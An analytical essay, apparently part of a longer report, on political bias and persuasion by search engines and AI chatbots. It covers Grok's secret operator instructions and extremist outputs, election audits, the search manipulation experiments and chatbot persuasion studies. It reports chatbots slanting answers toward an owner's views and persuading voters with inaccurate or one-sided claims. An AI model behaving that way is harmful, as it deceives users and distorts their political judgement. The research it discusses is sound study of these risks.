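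There is a reasonable case for a standard of this kind. The government is buying a tool for its own staff, and a tax office would not want a chatbot that volunteers opinions about tax policy. Requiring a seller to reveal its standing instructions would also help expose a secret slant. As a buyer, the government has more freedom to set conditions than the states had in *Moody v. NetChoice*, where they were regulating what platforms showed the public.

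The objection is that officials appointed by one party will decide what counts as ideological. The order's only example of a dogma comes from the left, so a developer that wanted to keep its contracts would have more reason to worry about offending conservatives than liberals. Requiring "truth-seeking" doesn't solve this, because the parties disagree about some facts. An official who regarded climate science as ideology could treat an accurate answer about it as a breach. Hall observes in *AI's Political Architecture* that the administration had not explained how to define or measure ideological bias, or how to avoid sliding into censorship.

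Pressure on a developer's government business could also change the answers the public sees, because developers sell the public versions of the same models. According to 商傳媒, Trump called Anthropic a radical left, "woke" company and ordered agencies to stop using its products after it refused to let the Pentagon use them without restrictions. Anthropic sued, and Trump later said he no longer considered it a security threat. The dispute was about limits on use, not slanted answers, but other developers could see that being called "woke" might lose them government business. Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic publicised its political neutrality as the administration's campaign intensified. The timing does not prove that the company gave in to pressure, since it says it has trained Claude to be even-handed since early 2024.

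A less political standard would focus on disclosure. An agency could require sellers to publish the instructions they give their models, along with test results, and let users compare models, without deciding which answers are ideological. The agency would still need some minimum standard of accuracy, and officials could misuse that too, but independent experts can check an alleged factual error more easily than an accusation of dogma.

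### Grok's changing instructions

The clearest public examples in 2025 of an operator's instructions changing political answers came from Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. In February, users got Grok to reveal a standing instruction to ignore all sources saying that Musk or Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said that an employee who had recently come from OpenAI had added the instruction without approval, and that it did not reflect the company's values. xAI removed it.

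An answer written under that instruction could have contained only true statements. A user who asked who spreads the most misinformation would have received a selection of facts that protected the company's owner, and could not have detected this from the text. OpenAI calls this kind of bias asymmetric coverage. Anthropic's test, which uses pairs of opposing requests, might well have missed it, since Grok could have argued equally well for both parties' policies.

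On 14 May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated posts on X, Musk's social network. The next day xAI said that someone, whom it did not name, had made an unauthorised change directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. It promised to publish Grok's instructions, require a review before employees could change them, and monitor the answers around the clock.

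If xAI's account of both incidents is accurate, the company did not decide to deceive anyone. It might still have been reckless by Grimmelmann's standard, because after February it knew that one employee could change Grok's political answers unchecked. Whoever wrote the secret instructions, users mistook the resulting replies for Grok's usual assessment.

Publishing Grok's instructions helped only partly, because published instructions may not include everything that reaches the model. In July users could read a new line instructing Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Shortly afterwards Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. xAI apologised and blamed separate code, active for 16 hours, that had instructed Grok to match the tone of the posts it was answering and made it repeat extremist views from them.

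Later that month users noticed that the newly released Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering questions about subjects such as Israel and the Palestinians. According to xAI, nobody had told it to do this; when asked what it thought, the model reasoned that it had no opinions of its own but that xAI had built it, so it looked for what the company or Musk had said. If that explanation is right, the federal rule against intentionally encoded judgements would not cover this behaviour, even though the owner's views were influencing the answers. xAI added an instruction that Grok's responses should come from independent analysis and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

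## Measuring bias and its effect on opinion

Users found most of Grok's slants by chance. Researchers look for bias more systematically through audits, in which they send a search engine or chatbot a fixed set of queries and record what it returns. Audits don't measure whether a slant changes anyone's mind, so researchers also run experiments in which they slant the results themselves and ask people for their opinions before and after seeing them.

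### An audit of two elections

Many auditors use bots, which are automated browsers that type and scroll like a person. The bots start without a search history and can search at the same moment from different places, so timing and past behaviour are unlikely to explain differences between their results. The auditor then classifies the results and compares them with a baseline.

Damião, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models*, audited Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo in the week before the European Parliament election of June 2024, and again before the US presidential election that November. Their bots searched from five European countries and 15 American counties. The queries named no party; one was "who should I vote for european elections 2024". The bots collected about 4,360 first pages of results, and the team gathered 205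 answers from the chatbots ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot.

The researchers counted which parties and politicians appeared in the headlines and web addresses of search results, or in the full text of a chatbot's answer. A language model picked out the names, and people checked its output. Most search results led to general information about the elections. In Europe, 7% of Bing's results named a party or politician, compared with 59% of Google's in the United States.

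The team sorted the European parties into five groups, from radical left to radical right. The radical right came up more often than any other group on all four search engines, and on Yahoo and DuckDuckGo it came up more often than the other four groups combined. Whether that is too often depends on the baseline:

| Baseline for the radical right's share of mentions | Google | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
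| Equal shares for all five groups | Too high | Too high |
| Seats won in 2019 | Too high by 32 points | Too high |
| Seats projected from polls | Too high by 30 points | Too high |
| Share of media coverage | Too high by 17 points | Not too high |

ChatGPT is biased by three of these four standards and Google by all four, though the size of Google's bias varies greatly with the standard used. The figures imply that the media gave the radical right about 13 points more attention than its poll support would predict, so over two fifths of Google's 30-point excess could reflect journalists' choices about what to cover.

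Each baseline can be defended. Past election results favour large parties but put any party that has grown since at a disadvantage. Polls are more current, but a party can be newsworthy for reasons other than its popularity. Media coverage accounts for that, but using it as a baseline treats the media's own slant as normal. Equal shares would give the Greens as much room as the mainstream right, which has far more voters.

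An older method measures a search engine's bias by comparing its results with the average across several engines. It would have missed most of the European pattern, because all four engines leaned the same way. DuckDuckGo and Yahoo also get many of their results from Bing, so the average would have depended heavily on one company's index.

In the United States, the search engines mentioned the two main parties about equally often, but Google stood out in the issues its results covered. When the bots asked which issues mattered most, 83% of the issues in Google's results were ones that, according to surveys, Republican voters cared about more than Democratic voters did. This included the economy, which matters to nearly everyone. Without it, the figure was 62%. Results about these issues do not necessarily help Republicans, because a page about the economy or immigration may criticise Republican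 policy.

The same problem affects the European figures. The researchers did not measure tone, so a headline warning voters about a far-right party counted the same as a flattering one. Damião and colleagues reply, citing earlier research, that visibility influences votes whatever the tone. That is a good reason to care about the pattern, but judging whether Google favours the radical right also requires knowing what the pages say.

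An audit of results also cannot establish why they are skewed. *Evaluation Metrics for Measuring Bias in Search Engine Results* (2022) distinguishes bias in the ranking algorithm from bias in the corpus, the pages available to rank. If eight in ten pages about an election discuss one party, an unbiased algorithm will probably return mostly pages about that party. Damião's team suggests several other explanations, including greater demand for pages about the radical right, better search engine optimisation by its parties, and deliberate changes by the search engines' operators. The effect of demand is hard to separate from that of ranking, because people click more on pages they are shown more often.

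Other auditors classify the sources instead of counting names. Aral and colleagues found that Google's AI search linked to fewer left-leaning sources and more centrist and right-leaning ones than its traditional search did. AI search could have moved closer to the centre if traditional results lean left, but it has moved to the right if they were already balanced.

### What Google showed and what people chose

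Bots type the queries that researchers give them, so Robertson, Green and colleagues studied what real people see in *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (2022, published in *Nature* in 2023). They asked American volunteers to install a browser extension during the 2018 and 2020 elections. The extension saved about 333,000 pages of Google results, from 276 people in 2018 and 459 in 2020. Other records showed which results people followed and which sites they visited overall.

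The researchers gave each news site a score from −1, if only Democrats shared it on Twitter, to 1, if only Republicans did. They then compared the average scores for strong Republicans and strong Democrats:

| Gap between strong Republicans and strong Democrats | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| News that Google showed them | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| Google results they followed | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| All the news they visited online | 0.206 | 0.134 |

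Google showed the two groups fairly similar news, but people chose news closer to their own side. Age, other personal characteristics and query wording explained most of the small gap in what Google showed. Unreliable news followed a similar pattern. It appeared on 2.05% of result pages in 2018 and 0.72% in 2020. About 12% of participants accounted for 90% of visits to unreliable sites.

This is good evidence against the "filter bubble", the idea that Google feeds each side its own news. It is much weaker evidence on whether Google shows everyone the same slant, because moving every user's results 0.2 points to the left would leave the gap between Republicans and Democrats unchanged. The average score doesn't show whether there is such a slant either, because, as the researchers point out, a score of 0 does not mean that a site is neutral. Users' choices also depend partly on the ranking,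 since people can only follow results that Google has shown them and tend to pick those near the top.

### The search engine manipulation effect

Ronald Robertson had earlier worked with the psychologist Robert Epstein on the best-known experiments about biased rankings. They published five of them in a 2015 paper, with 4,556 participants in total. *America's Digital Shield* (Epstein, 2023), written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, reproduces the paper.

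In the first three experiments, 306 people in San Diego had to choose between Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, the candidates for prime minister in Australia's 2010 election. Hardly any knew much about either. They read short biographies and said whom they would vote for. They then had up to 15 minutes to use a mock search engine called Kadoodle, which offered 30 real results linking to copies of real web pages, before voting again.

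Everyone had access to the same 30 pages, and only the order differed. Independent raters had scored how far each page favoured one candidate. One group saw the most pro-Gillard pages first and the most pro-Abbott pages last, and a second group saw the reverse. The control group saw a mixed order that favoured neither candidate.

The fourth experiment repeated the third online with 2,100 Americans. The fifth took place in India during the 2014 general election, with 2,150 undecided voters. Each of its three groups saw results that favoured a different one of the three main candidates, and there was no neutral group.

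Epstein and Robertson report the effect as "vote manipulation power", or VMP. They count the people in the biased groups who choose the favoured candidate before and after the search:

VMP = (supporters after − supporters before) ÷ supporters before

If 30 people in 100 support a candidate before searching and 40 do afterwards, VMP is 10 ÷ 30, or 33%, but support has risen by only 10 percentage points. The measure also depends on where support starts. A rise from 10 to 20 would give a VMP of 100%, and a rise from 60 to 70 would give 17%, though in both cases the net change is ten people. The paper's own counts allow a conversion:

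| Experiment | People in biased groups | Supporters before | Supporters after | VMP | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego 1 | 68 | 31 | 46 | 48.4% | 22.1 |
| San Diego 2 | 68 | 30 | 49 | 63.3% | 27.9 |
| San Diego 3 | 68 | 30 | 41 | 36.7% | 16.2 |
| United States, online | 1,400 | 701 | 961 | 37.1% | 18.6 |
| India | 2,150 | 728 | 805 | 10.6% | 3.6 |

Epstein and Robertson's main claim is that biased rankings can shift the preferences of undecided voters "by 20% or more". That is true of vote manipulation power (VMP) in the four experiments with Australian candidates. In India, where people knew the candidates and a real campaign was under way, VMP was about half that. Epstein and Robertson raised it to 19.8% by excluding 56 people who had moved in the opposite direction. Removing people who contradict an effect is bound to make it look larger.

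The online American experiment still shows a large effect. After searching, support for Gillard rose by 24.6 points in the group shown pro-Gillard results, and support for Abbott rose by 12.6 points in the group shown pro-Abbott results. The control group also moved towards Gillard, by 6.3 points, so the pages themselves may have favoured her a little. Relative to the control group, each biased ranking raised support for the candidate it favoured by between 18 and 19 points.

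VMP can also mislead people who use it to predict elections. Epstein and Robertson estimate the largest winning margin that a biased search engine could overturn by multiplying three numbers: the share of voters with internet access, the share of those who are undecided, and VMP. With 80% online, 10% of them undecided and a VMP of 25%, that margin is 2%.

The formula works only if the undecided voters start evenly divided. In an electorate of 1,000, 80 voters might be online and undecided. If they split 40 to 40, a 25% rise in the favoured candidate's support gives that candidate 50 votes and leaves the other with 30. The margin changes by 20 votes, or 2%, as the formula predicts. But if only 16 of the 80 start out supporting the favoured candidate, a 25% rise adds four supporters and changes the margin by eight votes, or 0.8%.

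Epstein and Robertson describe VMP in this formula as the proportion of undecided voters who can be swayed, which is a different quantity. In the even case, VMP is 25%, but only 10 of the 80 undecided voters changed sides. *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, a later paper in the same series, repeats the mistake by saying the 2015 study showed that biased results can shift "between 20% and 80% of undecided voters". The 80% was the VMP for a single subgroup, moderate Republicans.

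### Why the order matters

A biased order of results could shift opinion because people read more pages that favor one side, or because they take a high position as a sign of quality. There is evidence for both.

*Measuring and Addressing Indexical Bias in Information Retrieval* (2024) reports an independent test of whether biased rankings change opinions. Its researchers, who had devised a score for how one-sided a list of results is, randomly gave people either a very biased or a minimally biased order. The score predicted a change of opinion only among people who clicked through to an article, so seeing a slanted list was apparently not enough to change opinions in this experiment.

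Epstein thinks that people learn to trust the top result from everyday searches. A search for the governor of Texas puts the right answer first, so people expect the same of a search for the best candidate. In one of his experiments, politically biased results had less influence on people who had first used a search engine that placed the answers to simple questions at random positions.

Few people noticed the bias in the 2015 experiments, especially when the researchers disguised it by moving one result for the other candidate into third or fourth place. In India, 99.5% of participants showed no awareness of it. But the researchers asked only whether anything about the rankings had "bothered" participants, because a direct question might have suggested bias to them. The researchers accept that they probably undercounted the people who noticed.

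Epstein and Robertson also suggest that noticing the bias may strengthen its effect. In the online American experiment, VMP was 45.0% among the 120 people who noticed and 36.3% among everyone else. The first figure has a margin of error of more than 12 points, so the difference could easily be chance. People who noticed may also have read more closely. An explicit warning could work differently. *Evaluation Metrics for Measuring Bias in Search Engine Results* cites a 2017 experiment in which alerts about bias reduced its effect.

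### Answer boxes, voice assistants and other topics

In *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, Epstein, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested direct answers in three experiments with 1,736 Americans, again using the Australian candidates. Some participants saw a biased answer in a box above the search results, while others put questions to a simulation of Amazon's Alexa. Answer boxes produced a VMP of up to 38.6%. With the voice assistant, the VMP was more than 40% after a single question and above 65% after several questions with answers biased the same way.

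When search results were already biased, adding an answer box above them raised VMP from 44.1% to 48.7%, a difference that was not statistically significant, according to *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*. The box also reduced the average number of results people clicked from 4.25 to 3.35. A biased box may therefore matter most when the results beneath it are balanced, because it makes people less likely to read them.

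Epstein and Li (2024), in *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, repeated the search experiment on topics other than elections, with 1,137 people who had no strong opinion on the topic. The number of people choosing the view favoured by the search results rose by 25.0% on whether artificial intelligence is useful or dangerous, 30.9% on fracking and 17.8% on whether people are born gay. On artificial intelligence, the increase was from 124 to 155 out of 246 people, or 12.6 percentage points. The researchers did not disguise the bias, and 38.2% of people in the biased groups noticed it.

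The original group ran these replications on its own mock search engine. In August 2026, *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) reported an outside test of a similar idea. The experiment was preregistered, meaning the researchers recorded their plans in advance, and concerned ranked-choice voting, in which voters list candidates in order of preference. Participants used AI-supported search that returned information either for or against ranked-choice voting, in either a neutral or a very sycophantic (flattering and agreeable) tone.

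The slant of the information strongly affected attitudes, and sycophancy had a smaller, separate effect. People who believed that machines are objective were more susceptible to the slant, and people who already knew about ranked-choice voting were less susceptible. More surprisingly, people who trusted AI more beforehand were also less susceptible. The experiment compared two opposite slants without a balanced condition, so it cannot show how far either slant moved people from the views they would have held after receiving balanced information.

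### Does Google shift elections?

Epstein told the Senate subcommittee that Google "shifted more than 2.6 million votes to Hillary Clinton" in 2016. He added that, without a monitoring system, Google could shift 6.4 million to 25.5 million votes in the 2024 presidential election. Google denies the accusation and says it has never re-ranked results to manipulate political sentiment.

The claim about 2016 is true only if Google's results favoured Clinton relative to some reasonable baseline, undecided voters saw them, and they changed enough votes without other influences cancelling them out. The experiments mainly tested whether results can change preferences. They measured people's stated intentions a few minutes after a single search, and Epstein and Robertson acknowledged in 2015 that the effect might be temporary. They speculated that repeated exposure over a campaign would strengthen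 it, but voters also see advertisements, debates and news from both sides. The Indian result suggests that the effect is much smaller when voters are familiar with the candidates.

Epstein's group records search results from volunteers' computers to find out what Google showed. Clinton dismissed the 2016 estimate because the monitoring project had included only 21 undecided voters. That objection is weaker than it sounds, because the volunteers' role was to record what Google showed, and they captured more than 13,000 searches. A larger problem is that a slant in those results could have come from the available pages or the searchers' wording, as *Evaluation Metrics for Measuring Bias in Search Engine Results* warns. Epstein and Robertson themselves also wrote that ordinary market forces could push one candidate to the top.

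The later studies do not settle the matter. Robertson's team recorded real users' results in 2018 and 2020 but mainly tested whether the results differed between supporters of different parties. Damião's team found in 2024 that Google gave more space to Republican voters' issues. That fits badly with the idea of a long-running effort to help Democrats, but the team did not measure which candidate the pages favoured.

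Direct evidence of how search rankings affect votes would need a natural experiment. Epstein and Robertson cite one for television, in which economists compared American towns where the conservative channel Fox News had arrived with towns where it had not, and estimated that its arrival moved between 0.4% and 0.7% of votes to conservative candidates. The same comparison isn't possible for Google, because its search engine did not reach some towns years before others. The closest equivalent would be for Google to vary its ranking at random between districts and compare the votes, which few people would want it to do in a real election.

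### Chatbots that argue

A chatbot can answer people's objections, whereas a search engine can only choose which pages they see first. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults and 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a model instructed to change their mind. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

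The average effect was 9.4 points. One version of GPT-4o shifted opinions by 11.8 points, and an earlier version of the same model by 8.6. Conversations were more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, by 2.9 points for GPT-4o and 3.6 for GPT-4.5. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of GPT-4o's conversations remained.

Tailoring the arguments to the person added less than half a point on average. Telling the model to focus on facts and evidence added 2.3 points compared with only telling it to be persuasive, and worked better than storytelling or appeals to moral values. Each additional checkable claim was associated with an effect about 0.3 points larger.

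However, in two American studies reported in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic message. Hackenburg's experiments were unusually large and so could detect smaller differences, but they also covered different issues and countries.

Making factual claims made the chatbots more persuasive, but the claims were often wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues used a model with web search to check 466,769 claims, after confirming that its ratings mostly matched those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, it rated 62% accurate when the chatbot was instructed to concentrate on facts and 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimate that a chatbot combining all the most persuasive features would move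 people by 15.9 points, or 26.5 if they initially disagreed, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

The falsehoods may be a by-product of making so many claims. After accounting for the total number of claims, the researchers found no evidence that conversations with more inaccurate claims were more persuasive. They also told one model to use fabricated information, which did not make it significantly more persuasive. However, this instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so the experiment is a weak test of whether lying affects persuasion. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* nevertheless summarised the research as showing that AI is equally persuasive whether it tells the truth or lies.

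The trade-off between persuasion and accuracy seems avoidable. Training open models to imitate earlier successful conversations raised the share of accurate claims by 4.9 points and left their persuasiveness about the same. A second method generated at least 12 possible replies at each turn and chose the one predicted to be most persuasive. With open models, this increased persuasion by 2.3 points and cut accuracy by 2.2 points. The method selected replies only for their predicted effect on opinion, so nothing stopped it from choosing a persuasive but false one.

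Another set of experiments concerned real candidates. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in *Nature* in December 2025, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had people talk to a chatbot that supported one of the two leading candidates in a national election. The American experiment had 2,306 participants, and the chatbot's instructions were to be positive, respectful and fact-based, according to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*

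Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs* reports that Trump supporters who talked to a pro-Harris chatbot moved almost four points towards her on a 100-point scale, and that Harris supporters who talked to a pro-Trump chatbot moved more than two points towards him. In Canada and Poland, where Scientific American puts the samples at about 1,500 and 2,100 people, the average shift was about ten points. The largest effect came from a 500-person experiment on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, which most voters had probably thought about less than the presidency.

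These points do not convert directly into votes. Suppose 0 means firmly for Trump and 100 firmly for Harris. Someone who moves from 10 to 14 will almost certainly still vote for Trump, while someone who moves from 48 to 52 might switch. An average shift of four points could therefore change many votes or hardly any, depending on how many people start near the middle.

Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, note that the chatbots' effects on voters exceed those of typical political advertising and that about a third of the American effect remained after a month. They add that people in real campaigns hear competing messages and can ignore a chatbot. Hackenburg's team similarly cautions that people may be least likely to have the long, fact-filled conversations that persuade best unless they are paid to. In every country Lin's team studied, chatbots supporting right-leaning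 candidates made more inaccurate claims, despite instructions to stick to facts.

### Telling persuasion from manipulation

Suppose 40 people in 100 support a new tax, and 50 do after talking to a chatbot. The new supporters may have learnt something true and important, heard only one side, or believed an invented statistic. The shift is ten points in every case, so its size cannot show whether the chatbot manipulated them. Argyle, in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, writes that democracies depend on persuasion, and that voters ideally change their minds when they meet a better argument.

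A control group shows what people would think without the conversation, but that opinion may be poorly informed. A more useful comparison would add a third group that reads a briefing approved by both supporters and opponents of the tax. If support in that group also rises to about 50, the chatbot probably changed opinion about as much as the evidence would have. If it stays at 40, the chatbot's extra ten points need another explanation, such as errors or a one-sided selection of facts. This works only if the two sides can agree on a briefing.

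Both chatbot teams checked accuracy, which catches the invented statistic but not a misleading choice of true facts. David Rand, a senior author of both papers, says in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that "even arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission". Researchers could measure omission by asking the tax's opponents for the most important facts the chatbot left out, showing them to participants and asking for their opinion again. If the ten-point shift disappears, it depended on participants not having heard those facts.

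The same test would help with reordered search results. After the second vote, everyone could read the pages they had skipped. If the preferences of the pro-Gillard and pro-Abbott groups then converged, the order had mostly worked by keeping people from seeing some information. If their preferences still differed, the first pages had probably affected how people judged the later ones.

Awareness matters too, because several accounts of manipulation require the influence to be hidden. Lin's participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025), and they changed their minds anyway. That looks more like open advocacy than manipulation, though they did not know which of its claims were false. Kadoodle's users had no such warning. An experimenter could choose half the participants at random and tell them who had arranged the results and why. If the effect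 shrank sharply in that half, it had depended on concealment. The influence could still be improper even if the effect did not shrink, since labels barely reduced sales of the sponsored books in Salvi's experiment.

Finally, researchers could explain the procedure to participants afterwards, let them check the claims, and ask whether they still endorse their new opinion. This differs from measuring how long an effect lasts, because a false belief can sustain an opinion for a month. Endorsement is also imperfect evidence. Some people defend any choice they have made, and others may disown a good argument when they learn that a machine was trying to persuade them. Giving the same explanation to people who had talked to an accurate and balanced chatbot would show how many change their answer only because they learned this.
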